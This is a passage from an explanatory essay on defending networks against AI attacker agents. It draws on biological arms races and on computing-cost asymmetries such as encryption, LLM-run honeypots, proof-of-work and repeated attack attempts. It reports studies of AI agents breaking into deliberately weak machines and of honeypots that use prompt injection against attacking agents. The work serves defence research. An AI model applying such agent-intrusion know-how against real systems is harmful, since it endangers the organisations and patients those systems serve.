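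These *egg signatures* work like the tagged database commands that might have stopped the attack in Argentina. Each host accepts only eggs that carry its own tag, and a cuckoo finch lays eggs with the same tag in every nest. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (2026) describes another host, the zitting cisticola, whose eggs fall into six types to the human eye. If all six were equally common, the tag would hold about 2.6 bits of information, and a parasite laying at random would match one nest in six on those features.

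Excellent mimicry can still fail to fool a host. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, studied the African cuckoo, whose eggs on average almost perfectly match those of its host, the fork-tailed drongo, and vary just as widely. In 114 trials, they replaced a drongo's egg with another drongo's to learn how different a foreign egg had to be before the owner removed it. They then simulated cuckoos laying at random and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7 per cent of the cuckoo eggs.

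At that rate a cuckoo would have to lay about 16 eggs for each one that a drongo accepted, though this figure comes from a model rather than a count of rejected cuckoo eggs. Laying that many eggs is hard on a bird, whereas a program can make 16 attempts in a moment unless something stops it. The drongos' vigilance also led them to throw out an egg of their own in six of the trials.

Egg variation helps a host only if it checks its nest, and it makes checking easier. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) compared prinias with red-faced cisticolas, another host of the cuckoo finch. Prinia eggs were about 70 per cent more varied, but prinias tolerated larger differences between their own eggs and foreign ones. In simulations, the extra variation roughly made up for the less careful checking. The simulations predicted that prinias would reject 49 per cent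 of cuckoo finch eggs and cisticolas 52 per cent, although the cisticola figure rests on only seven cuckoo finch eggs.

Varied eggs probably have drawbacks too, such as poorer camouflage or less protection from the sun. Spottiswoode and Stevens point to village weavers, whose eggs became less varied after people introduced the birds to places without the cuckoo that exploits them.

### How fast forgers follow

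The 2012 study compared eggs collected mostly in the 1970s and 1980s with eggs from 2007 to 2009, all from the same part of Zambia. Over that period, both species' egg colours became more varied, and the most common colour of cuckoo finch eggs changed from red to blue.

Cuckoo finch eggs were clearly evolving to follow prinia eggs. Old cuckoo finch eggs matched old prinia eggs much better than new ones did, while new cuckoo finch eggs matched new prinia eggs only slightly better than old ones did. But the two species' eggs also matched more closely in the earlier period. Spottiswoode and Stevens infer that the prinias may have been diversifying faster than the cuckoo finches.

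Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, studied egg markings instead of colour and found something closer to a draw. They measured the complexity of the patterns on 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. Prinia patterns were 58 per cent more complex, and prinias use this difference to spot cuckoo finch eggs. Complexity increased over the 50 years, but the mimicry did not become detectably better.

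Dixit and colleagues conclude that host birds and the parasites that mimic their eggs changed at similar rates. In their estimates, though, the parasites' eggs seemed to gain complexity faster, and in one version of the analysis the margin of error for this difference only just included zero. The parasites may be catching up too slowly for the study to detect.

Both studies are correlational, so something other than the arms race could have changed the eggs. Dixit and colleagues consider predators an unlikely cause because the main ones at the site are snakes, which hunt mostly by smell and heat. They also doubt that a warming climate was the cause, because it should favour fewer markings.

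### What carries over to AI attackers

None of these experiments tested an AI agent, so applying their results to AI attackers is an inference. Variation seems to slow learning when the attacker has to specialise. A jay that learns one pattern overlooks others, and a cuckoo finch can't change its egg to match the eggs already in a nest. Variation should help less against an attacker that can learn many patterns at once.

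AI agents can be of either sort. When researchers changed the addresses on a simulated company network, an agent that had memorised the old ones failed, but a language-model agent read the new ones. Rouxii's guided agents used one set of instructions for three types of decoy, and looking for one type doesn't seem to have made them overlook the others.

Suppose the hospital hides one real server among 99 decoys and divides the decoys about equally among ten designs. Suppose also that the attacker never mistakes the real server for a decoy, and that it spots 97 per cent of the decoys whose design it knows and 19 per cent of the rest. These are the rates for Rouxii's guided and unaided agents.

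| Designs the attacker knows | Share of decoys it spots | Average tries to reach the real server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 41 |
| 1 | 27% | 37 |
| 5 | 58% | 22 |
| 9 | 89% | 6 |
| All 10 | 97% | 2.5 |

An attacker gains little from learning a design if it can look for only one at a time, but an attacker that knows all ten does as well as if the hospital had used a single design. A language model may need only longer instructions to learn ten designs, although it is unclear how many it could use before confusing them.

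The designs also have to differ in ways that matter to the attacker. Even when every target was unique, people learned to find them because the targets still had something in common. Similarly, ten designs from one language model might all contain the same mistake.

Egg signatures suggest that variation works best when the attacker has to prepare before it can see the target. A cuckoo finch can't match its egg to the nest it will lay in, so the egg fails in most nests. Attack code written for one memory layout has the same weakness. Claude Mythos Preview's attacks avoided it by detecting the layout as they ran.

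## What do escaping prey and evolving hosts show?

When camouflage fails, many kinds of prey try to escape faster predators by zigzagging or bolting in odd directions. Biologists call this *protean behaviour*, after Proteus, the Greek god who changed shape to avoid capture. The usual explanation is that a fast predator has to aim for where the prey will be, which it can't predict if the prey follows no pattern.

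This resembles matching pennies, except that players in that game have to commit before seeing the other coin. A predator sees which way the prey turns and may still have time to correct its course. So random escape should help most against a predator that has already committed when the prey moves.

### Desert rodents

Owls and snakes commit to a strike early, aiming where they expect the prey to be. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, studied rodents that both predators hunt. The researchers caught two species of jerboa, which hop on their hind legs, and one species of jird, which runs on all fours, in the desert of Xinjiang, north-western China. They released each animal into a fenced area five metres square, where a person at each end startled it with sudden movements and loud noises.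 They then used video to calculate the entropy of the animal's next position relative to its current one.

The more erratic jerboa species scored about 5.7 bits higher than the jird. The other jerboa species scored about 1.9 bits higher than the jird, which was not quite statistically significant. These results come from only five animals of the more erratic species and three each of the other jerboa and the jird. The measure reflects how widely an animal's movements vary, not whether each movement can be predicted from the one before. An animal that strictly alternated between left and right could score well and still be as predictable as the hospital technician who alternates between two systems.

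No predator tried to catch these animals, so the benefit of unpredictable movement is an inference. Jerboas spent more time in the open than jirds did, and Moore and colleagues argue that only an animal that escapes well can do so safely. That is plausible, but greater speed or higher leaps could also explain why jerboas spent more time in the open.

Fruit flies provide some evidence that unpredictable movement helps prey survive real predators. *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival* reports that flies raised under the threat of predation turned more variably as adults and survived better. A later paper, *Dietary Escitalopram Reduces Movement Variability and Enhances Behavioral Predictability in Drosophila melanogaster*, reports that spiders were less likely to catch the flies that turned most variably. But growing up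 near spiders also changes flies in other ways, including how fast they climb, so variable turning may not fully explain their better survival.

### Fish that hunted a robot

*Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics* (Szopa-Comley and Ioannou, 2022) reports the most direct test, which used predators that could correct their course. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou trained 28 blue acara cichlids, which chase guppies in the wild, to attack artificial prey that carried food. A robot under the tank moved the prey with magnets and made it flee when a fish came within 27 centimetres. The prey always fled at the same angle to the fish's approach for half the fish, and at a new random angle in each of 20 trials for the other half.

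Random escape gave the prey no clear benefit. Fish took about as long on average to catch unpredictable prey as predictable prey, although the two groups hunted differently.

Prey that fled directly away took longest to catch. Fish that had learned to expect this made up for it by approaching faster, before the prey moved. Fish facing prey that fled in random directions couldn't adjust their speed in advance, so they approached at a medium speed every time. They then accelerated harder once they saw where the prey was going, at least in the 117 trials where it fled partly towards them.

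The fish never learned to predict the robotic prey's escape angle. Their approach speeds were unrelated to the angle it was about to choose, as expected from the theory of mixed strategies. Randomness made the angle unpredictable but didn't protect the prey, because the fish didn't need to know the angle in advance.

The prey in this experiment was fairly slow and swam in a straight line after its first turn. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou suggest that random escape may work better against ambush predators, which rarely adjust a strike once it has begun. They also note that the extra acceleration could tire a predator over a longer chase. The comparison of capture times covers only 23 fish, so it could have missed a small benefit. It also leaves out trials in which the fish took more than ten seconds, on the grounds that those fish probably weren't motivated. If random escapes made some fish give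 up, excluding those trials would have hidden the effect.

### Prey that watch the predator

Real prey can also respond to what the predator does. In *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* (Sandhu, Gulrez and Mansell, 2020), 40 people played predator or prey on opposite sides of a transparent board. A metronome kept both players at the same speed. In three rounds, the prey followed a set path that was regular, partly random or random, and in the fourth it moved freely.

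Prey that moved freely kept much further from their pursuers than prey on any set path. On average, pursuers stayed slightly closer to prey on random paths than to prey on the regular path. But pursuers may have hung back from prey on the regular path to cut it off, so average distance doesn't reliably show which prey would have been caught.

The players had equal speed, so the experiment provides little evidence about a slower defender. It does suggest that watching the attacker and reacting can work better than moving at random. Similarly, in *Perry*, decoys protected the Equifax network far better when the defence reacted to contact with them.

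### Reaction time

Even a predator that can change course needs a moment to react. Koopmans, de Roos and Martin (2026), in *The allometry of vertebrate pursuit predation*, studied how much this matters with a model called the *turning gambit*. A fast predator closes in from behind, and the prey turns sharply at the last moment. Let v be the prey's speed divided by the predator's, and r the radius of the prey's tightest turn divided by the radius of the predator's. If the predator reacts instantly, the prey can escape only when

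v > √r.

So prey half as fast as its predator needs a turning radius less than a quarter as large.

Koopmans and colleagues estimated speeds and turning radii from body size for many pairs of vertebrates. If predators reacted instantly, most should catch smaller prey in water and, by a narrower margin, in the air, while the two sides should be evenly matched on land. But recorded hunts show nearly the opposite pattern, with the highest success rates on land. Predatory fish attacking small fish at spawning sites succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, even though the model predicted a large advantage for them.

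With a reaction delay of 50 or 100 milliseconds added for the predator, every prey animal in the data could now escape if it turned at the right time. A predator moving at 20 metres a second travels another metre in its old direction during a 50-millisecond delay, so a slow reaction is a bigger disadvantage for a faster predator.

The prey must also time its turn well, because the predator can adjust if the turn comes too early and will catch the prey if it comes too late. With a 50-millisecond delay, land and air animals typically have about a second in which to start the turn, while most water animals have less than a tenth of a second. The model overstates the prey's chances of escape, because it assumes they turn at the best moment and leaves out their reaction times. It also treats animals as points that move at constant speed.

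Nothing in this model is random. The prey escapes because the predator reacts late, much as a network change helps only if it comes before the attacker uses what it learned. Unpredictability probably matters because a predator could make up for its delay by anticipating the turn. Koopmans and colleagues suggest that predators in water may especially need to do this, since most of their prey can turn fully around before the predators react.

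### The Red Queen

Some defenders evolve more slowly than their attackers. Bacteria can go through many generations while their host goes through one, so they have many more chances to adapt. Many hosts that reproduce slowly survive despite this disadvantage.

The *Red Queen hypothesis* offers an explanation. *Escape from the Red Queen* (2011) traces the name to *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice she must keep running just to stay in the same place. Parasites that can infect the most common type of host spread fastest. Hosts that clone themselves have offspring of the same type, so the parasites are already suited to them. Sexual reproduction mixes the parents' genes into new combinations, which parasites adapted to the last generation may not infect as easily.

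Suppose an offspring can inherit either of two versions of each of ten genes that affect infection. This gives 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, or ten bits of entropy if all are equally likely. They usually aren't, because genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together.

The hypothesis also helps to explain why sex is common even though producing males, which don't bear offspring, can cut the number of descendants by as much as half. Like re-randomisation, this genetic mixing has a downside and may be worthwhile only if the attacker keeps adapting.

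### Worms against an evolving bacterium

In *Running with the Red Queen*, Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011) tested this on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm that can either fertilise itself or mate with a male. They bred five populations that could only self-fertilise, five that could only reproduce by mating, which biologists call *outcrossing*, and five that could do both. They exposed the populations to a chemical that causes mutations, to create genetic variation for evolution to act on.

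Each population then faced three conditions for up to 30 generations: no live parasite, a deadly bacterium that never changed, or the same bacterium evolving alongside the worms. To make the bacterium evolve, the researchers passed on only bacteria from worms that had died within 24 hours.

| Worms | No parasite | Unchanging bacterium | Evolving bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fertilising only | All 5 survived | All 5 survived | All 5 extinct within 20 generations |
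| Able to do both | All 5 survived | All 5 survived | All 5 survived |
| Outcrossing only | All 5 survived | All 5 survived | All 5 survived |

The self-fertilising worms survived the unchanging bacterium but died out when it could adapt and they couldn't keep up, so its initial strength alone didn't wipe them out. In the three self-fertilising populations that lasted more than ten generations, the share of worms killed in a day more than tripled over those ten generations. The outcrossing worms had a lower death rate at the end of the experiment than at the start, even though their bacteria had also become more dangerous.

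Among worms that could either self-fertilise or outcross (mate with another worm), outcrossing rose from 20 to over 70 per cent within eight generations, whether or not the bacterium was evolving. Outcrossing then fell back where the bacterium stayed the same, but remained high where the bacterium kept evolving.

But the benefit depends on several conditions. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, introduced a few worms capable of self-fertilising into outcrossing populations and exposed them to four strains of one bacterial species. Self-fertilisation spread unless the bacteria were both evolving and highly lethal. Parrish, Penley and Morran (2016), in *The Integral Role of Genetic Variation in the Evolution of Outcrossing*, found that outcrossing increased under attack in genetically varied populations but not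 in inbred ones. Mixing genes helps little when they are all alike, and a network likewise gains little from reshuffling a short list of addresses.

A different bacterium gave a less favourable result. *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing* (Masri, Schulte and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in which males became less common as worms and bacteria evolved together, because the bacterium harmed males more.

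It is also unclear how much unpredictability helped the worms in the 2011 experiment. Outcrossing produces offspring that the bacteria haven't encountered, but it also combines useful mutations from different worms in one animal. This second effect is closer to repair, because a worm with better resistance may survive even if the bacteria have encountered its type before. Slowinski and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments don't settle which effect matters.

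Unpredictability should matter most if each parasite can infect only certain types of host. In *Dynamism under the hood*, Graham and Chang van Oordt (2026) describe new experiments in which the outcome of infection depended strongly on which host type met which parasite type, so no single type would win every pairing. But according to *Temperature Alters Specificity in a Host–Parasite Interaction* (2026), this pattern may not hold when the environment changes.

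### A parasite that keeps changing its coat

In some infections, the parasite is the weaker side. *Trypanosoma brucei*, which causes sleeping sickness, is a single cell that tsetse flies carry from one animal or person to another. It lives outside its host's cells, within reach of antibodies. Even so, an infection can last for years or decades because the parasite keeps changing its surface coat. Biologists call this *antigenic variation*, and the microbes that cause malaria and Lyme disease use it too.

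The coat consists of about ten million copies of one protein. *Targets of the human antibody response to the variant surface glycoprotein* (2025) explains that a parasite can remove the first few antibodies that stick to its coat by sweeping them into a pocket and digesting them. Once there are too many antibodies to remove, the immune system clears the blood of parasites with that coat. A few parasites survive because they have already switched to a different coat.

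Escrivani, Scheidt and colleagues (2023), in *Competition among variants is predictable and contributes to the antigenic variation dynamics*, put the switching rate at roughly one dividing cell in 10,000. In a population of a million, about 100 cells would switch each time the population divides. If antibodies killed all the others, these 100 survivors, dividing every six or seven hours, would grow back to a million in less than four days.

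The switches are far from random. The coats tend to appear in a predictable order, as researchers have known since the 1960s, and Escrivani and colleagues mention several populations that had independently switched to the same coat by day 18 of an infection. In *Genomic determinants of antigen expression hierarchy in African trypanosomes*, Keneskhanova, McWilliam and colleagues (2025) partly explain this order. A switch often begins with a break in the active coat gene, and the next coat depends on which other genes the cell can use to repair the break.

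The immune system can't exploit this order, because it has to encounter a coat before it can respond strongly to it. The parasite escapes because each coat is new to the host. An attacker that had read the list of coats could prepare for all of them in advance, so this defence would fail Kerckhoffs's test.

The list is also fairly short, since only about 500 of the parasite's roughly 2,500 coat genes are complete. Escrivani and colleagues calculate that a million parasites could display up to 400 different coats in a day, so they might soon run out of new ones.

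The parasite also builds new coats from parts of old ones. In *DNA damage drives antigen diversification in Trypanosoma brucei*, Smith, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the active coat gene at chosen places and found that the cells often patched it with short pieces of similar genes. The resulting coats differed enough from the original to help the parasite evade antibodies. More than three quarters of the known coat genes have relatives similar enough for this kind of repair.

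Building new coats takes time. Beaver, Keneskhanova and colleagues (2024), in *Tissue spaces are reservoirs of antigenic diversity for Trypanosoma brucei*, found that more than 75 per cent of the coats in infected mice existed only outside the blood, in tissues where the immune system clears parasites more slowly. In mice that couldn't make one important kind of antibody, clearance took longer and the parasites produced more coats.

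In the normal mice, the first coat disappeared from the blood by day 10, enough time for a fast-dividing parasite to go through more than 30 generations. The immune system is far more complex than the parasite, but the parasite is faster. A hospital is usually neither more complex nor faster than an AI attacker.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Evolution can preserve a species while most of its members die. According to Slowinski and colleagues, the bacterial strain in the 2011 worm experiment kills about 90 per cent of the worms it attacks, yet the outcrossing populations lasted all 30 generations. The trypanosomes that switch coats survive, but nearly all the others may die.

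Unlike a host population, a single hospital can't rebuild itself from a few survivors. If each serious attack has a 10 per cent chance of ruining it, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten of them. A national health service is more like a host population. If its hospitals run different systems, one attack is less likely to disable them all, though it may still disable some of them.

Natural attackers also improve within biological limits. Koopmans and colleagues give typical reaction delays of 20 to 200 milliseconds, and a fish can't replace its brain to react faster. Bacteria adapt through mutations, most of which are useless, and the useful ones spread as the bacteria reproduce. An AI agent can read about a defence before it attacks, and its user can replace the model overnight. Once one attacker finds a method that works, others can copy it the same day. A defence that has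 held for thousands of years against attackers that adapt through mutation may therefore fail much sooner against AI.

The evidence also has a survivorship bias, because biologists mostly study predators and prey, or parasites and hosts, that still exist. Someone who saw only the ten populations that survived alongside an evolving bacterium in the worm experiment, and not the five that died out, might have concluded that hosts generally keep up. Predators that can't catch enough food die out too, so the contests that remain in nature tend to be fairly even. We can learn little from them about what happens when one side suddenly gains a very large lead.

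Prey also have more at stake in a chase than predators do. A rabbit that loses dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal. Natural selection therefore usually acts more strongly on the rabbit's ability to escape than on the fox's ability to catch it, which biologists call the *life–dinner principle*. The cichlids may not have been trying their hardest. They could have caught predictable prey sooner by always approaching at top speed, but Szopa-Comley and Ioannou think they were aiming for an adequate capture time with less effort.

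The hospital also has more to lose than its attacker, but that doesn't give it better defences. Its attacker may risk less than a fox does. Every failed chase uses up a predator's energy and may injure it, while a failed attack by an AI agent may cost its user only a few dollars.

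## Who bears the greater computing cost?

A cost of a few dollars won't discourage an attacker who expects to earn thousands, so a defender wants each attack to cost much more. Whether the hospital can afford this depends on how quickly the attacker's cost grows as the hospital spends more. Some defences multiply the attacker's work for a small extra expense, but with others the two costs rise in proportion, so the side with more money can outspend the other.

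### What an extra key bit costs

Encryption gives the defender the best ratio. Suppose the hospital encrypts its backups with a random 128-bit key, and an attacker can test a trillion keys a second. Finding the key would take about 5 billion billion years on average. A computer a million times as fast would still need about 5 trillion years.

A million is roughly 2^20, so the faster computer helps the attacker about as much as shortening the key by 20 bits would. The hospital can cancel the gain by adding 20 bits. In practice it would switch from AES-128 to AES-256, two versions of the most widely used cipher. AES-256 scrambles the data in 14 rounds instead of 10, so the hospital's computers do about 40 per cent more work, while an attacker trying every key has to do 2^128 times as much as before.

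With a ratio this large, an attacker's lead in speed or breadth of search hardly matters. Replacing the key after every wrong guess adds far less protection, since it at most doubles the attacker's work.

However, the ratio applies only to attackers who try keys one after another. Nobody has proved that AES or any other practical cipher has no shortcut, and finding one would take a new discovery, not more computing speed. Encryption also doesn't protect data once it is decrypted. The hospital's records system has to decrypt a patient's file before a doctor can read it, so an intruder who takes over that system gets readable files without the key. An intruder can also delete encrypted backups without decrypting them.

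### Security that needs no computational assumption

A few methods stay secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The oldest is the *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message. Suppose the hospital wants to send the door code 4071, and both ends hold the random pad 8356. Adding the numbers digit by digit and dropping the tens gives 2327. An attacker who intercepts 2327 would get 4071 by trying the pad 8356 and 1999 by trying 1438, and every other four-digit code also has exactly one pad that produces it. All pads are equally likely, so the attacker learns nothing about the code from the intercepted number.

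The drawback is that the pad must be as long as the data, so a terabyte of backups needs a terabyte of random pad, which the hospital has to store as safely as the backups. The hospital can never use the same pad twice, because subtracting one coded message from the other removes the pad and reveals the difference between the originals. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no cipher can match the pad's secrecy with fewer possible keys than possible messages.

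*Secret sharing* is more practical for small secrets such as an encryption key. Adi Shamir's 1979 version can split a key among three people so that any two can recover it. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person holds one other point on the line. Two points fix the line. Through a single point there is a line to every possible key, so a thief with one share learns nothing, however much computing power they have. (Computers use a form of arithmetic with finitely many values, which keeps all keys equally likely.)

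The attacker's work then depends on how many places it must break into. That work grows only in proportion to the number of shares needed, and hardly at all if the same flaw gives access to every place where the hospital keeps a share.

### What AI found in cryptanalysis in 2026

AI systems made progress against the mathematics of encryption during 2026, although none of it broke a cipher in common use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two new attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. The model had earlier found mistakes in the code of several major cryptographic libraries, but the new attacks exploited weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

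The first attack is against HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering as a standard. The model found a symmetry that nobody had noticed. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that this symmetry was enough to recover a key for the smallest version in 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. That version exists only as a challenge for researchers. According to Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the attack lowers the estimated security of HAWK-512, a full-size version, from 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as little as 81.

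Losing 20 bits is equivalent to giving every attacker a computer a million times as fast. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each of the two discoveries cost about $100,000 and that the HAWK one took 60 hours. Such a discovery has to be paid for only once and then works against every key of that type.

The second attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack on a weakened version of AES-128 that uses seven of the usual ten rounds. That speedup amounts to eight to ten bits of security, but the attack still needs an impractical amount of data. Aumasson thinks it may be more significant that the model found no attack on the full cipher.

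In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about problems with many yes-or-no variables. The task is to find values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis was that each extra variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor, much as each key bit doubles it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm for n variables as roughly

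2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The exponent still grows, but by less and less per variable, so the fixed factor disappears.

This result has no direct practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm simply tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result also doesn't rule out one-way functions, because the algorithm is still slower than polynomial time. But many researchers had built on the hypothesis, and Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation just a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

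The finding closest to practice came on 30 November. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for some problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and its running time grows far more slowly than expected. NIST's new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are meant to protect data from future quantum computers, rely on problems of this kind. If constants are left out, doubling a size n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps in an exponential algorithm from 2^256 to 2^512. The number of steps in the new algorithm grows more like n^(log n), which rises only from 2^64 to 2^81.

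The constants matter a great deal here. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a review group of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions in use would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still infeasible. The standards also gain strength by adding components of size 256 rather than enlarging n, so the slow growth doesn't apply to them directly. Still, CIRG expects the attack to improve. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run.

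Defenders can prepare with little extra computing. CIRG recommends using the highest security level each application can support, building systems that can replace a scheme quickly, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. The hospital then has to run both schemes, but a well-designed combination stays secure until an attacker breaks both. NIST has already chosen a backup, HQC, that doesn't use lattices.

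Weaknesses in how people use the mathematics may be a more immediate problem. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to attack published cryptographic designs and found eight that failed at their stated settings or didn't meet their claims. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, whose envelopes could be opened to show any message. In every case the underlying hard problem was intact and the fault was in what the designers had built on it, so a longer key wouldn't have helped.

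### Decoys that cost money to run

Decoys add much less to the attacker's work, relative to the defender's, than keys do. If an attacker can't tell decoys from real servers, doubling the number of decoys roughly doubles both the computing the hospital needs to run them and the number of tries the attacker needs.

When an AI model writes a honeypot's replies, both sides also pay for computing during the attack. Vero and colleagues measured these costs for 20 pairings of five honeypot models with four attacking agents. On average, the attacker spent 3.5 times as much as the honeypot. The table shows the attacker's cost divided by the honeypot's for the cheapest attacker and for the one that generally spent the most.

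| Model running the honeypot | Gemini 3 Flash in a simple agent | Claude Code | Average over all four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1.2 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 1.4 | 14.8 | 8.9 |

The ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's depends mostly on which models the two sides choose. In four of the 20 pairings, the defender spent more. Without the pairings that used GPT 5.4 Nano, the average ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.2. An attacker who expects such honeypots could also use a cheaper model.

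Vero and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because their honeypot was wasteful. It called its model separately for every request and reread the whole conversation each time, while an agent could write one short script that sent many requests. An attacker could also exploit that waste by sending more requests. Over 80 requests, the honeypot rereads earlier exchanges 3,160 times in total. Over 800, it would do so almost 320,000 times, while the attacker's script would cost hardly any more to run. The researchers capped each side's spending at $10 a run, and a hospital would need a similar cap.

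A better ratio doesn't always mean a better decoy. When the researchers told the honeypots to try prompt injection, the average ratio rose to 4.6. But the agents recognised those honeypots twice as often and sent an average of 49 requests instead of 78.5, so the defender learned less about the agents. Typical runs cost less than a dollar, an amount that would matter only to someone attacking thousands of organisations.

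The defence that moves attackers to a copy of the application has more favourable costs because its planning happens only once. Roh and colleagues report a median planning cost of $2.02 to $2.40 per application and 7 to 16 minutes of the AI agents' time. Spread over a hundred attackers, that is about two cents each. The router needs only about 50 megabytes of memory. The larger expense is probably keeping the second copy of the application ready at all times.

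ARTEX, in contrast, processed a median of 9 to 14 million tokens (pieces of text) in each run, most of them billed at the reduced rate for text the model has already read. The extended version of the defence loses part of this cost advantage because its AI agent costs $1.76 to $1.92 per attacked run, and the researchers found no significant benefit from the extra features.

### Delays and limits on attempts

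Making an attacker wait takes little computing power on either side. Roh and colleagues delayed deceptive replies by two to four seconds, so a hundred in a row would take about five minutes. That delay would barely slow an attacker running a hundred sessions at once.

A limit on attempts is a much stronger defence. If a system locks an account after three wrong guesses at a random four-digit PIN, an attacker has a 0.03 per cent chance of getting in, regardless of computing power. But an attacker who can try 10,000 accounts should expect to get into about three, and the limit lets anyone lock out a legitimate user, such as a doctor, by typing three wrong PINs.

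### Proof-of-work

*Proof-of-work* requires computation for each request. The server sends a random puzzle, and the visitor's computer has to find a number that, combined with the puzzle, produces a hash starting with d zero bits. The only known method is trial and error, which takes 2^d attempts on average. The server checks the answer with a single hash.

Each extra zero doubles the visitor's work and adds none to the server's, so the ratio between them again grows exponentially. But honest visitors have to solve the same puzzles, which limits how many zeros the server can require. Suppose the hospital limits the average wait on an old phone to one second, and the phone can compute a million hashes a second. Its website can then require about 20 zeros. An attacker's server that is a hundred times as fast can solve more than eight million of these puzzles a day.

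Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton made the best-known case against the idea in "*Proof-of-Work*" *Proves Not to Work* (2004), when people hoped it would stop junk email. They estimated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard they would have to be if spammers solved them on other people's hacked computers and so didn't pay for the work. The two estimates were similar. Data from a large internet provider showed that puzzles that hard would also have stopped many legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of email.

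Proof-of-work puzzles came back into use in 2025, when many websites installed a program called Anubis to keep out the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. That August, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated that a small cloud machine could solve one puzzle for each of the 11,508 websites then using Anubis in about six minutes. Each puzzle took about 65,000 hashes, the machine could compute about two million a second, and each solution gave access for a week. The same month, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that AI crawlers could now solve the puzzles.

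Anubis kept many crawlers out at first, probably because they couldn't run its puzzle program at all, not because the puzzle took too much computing. It should have even less effect on an AI agent that is breaking into a system, since running the agent's model takes far more computing per request than solving the puzzle.

### Fifty attempts at a 4 per cent defence

Raising the cost of an attempt helps less if the attacker can afford many attempts. Suppose a defence stops 96 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

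1 − 0.96^N

If each attempt independently has a 4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A success takes 25 attempts on average, so if each attempt costs $10, the attacker should expect to pay about $250.

The result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the attack always works on 4 per cent of hospitals and never on the rest, fifty attempts on one hospital are no more likely to succeed than a single attempt, as with a classifier that keeps its noise fixed. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that today's mass attacks mostly work this way. Worms and networks of hijacked computers repeat one technique, so their attempts on a given target usually all fail or all succeed. AI agents could change this if they were creative enough to try something different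 each time.

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured how much agents vary. Four models each attacked an identical machine 100 times with the same instructions. The machine had three deliberately weak services, and the table shows how often each model broke into all three.

| Model | Full success in 100 runs | Different strategies | Commonest reason for stopping short |
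|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | Rarely failed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | Provider's outage cut 39 runs short |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | Used up its 25 steps |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 69 | Declared itself finished too early |

A failed run clearly didn't mean that the next would fail. If the weakest model's runs were independent, ten of them would include a full success 94 per cent of the time. (Claude's number of strategies isn't comparable with the others, because Erdem accidentally ran it with a setting that makes replies more random.)

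But the attempts in the same data were far from independent. Two of the models tried a password found on one service on another in 57 and 49 of their 100 runs, while the other two never did. If a reused password had been the only way in, 100 attempts by either of the other two would have achieved no more than one. The models may have differed because some could keep more of the conversation than others, which Erdem did not hold constant.

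These were also older models attacking a machine with obvious weaknesses. Agents that find different routes to an obvious flaw may all still miss the same subtle one. The 87 per cent is therefore closer to a worst case for a single model's repeated runs. An attacker can get nearer to that figure by using several different models.

### Layers, and attackers that learn

Adding independent defences also helps the defender. Suppose the hospital adds a second defence that independently lets through 4 per cent of the attempts that pass the first. Only 0.16 per cent of attempts get through both, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts falls from 87 to 8 per cent. A third such defence lowers it to 0.3 per cent.

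Lohn generalises this to n defences that each fail with probability p. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p^n)^N

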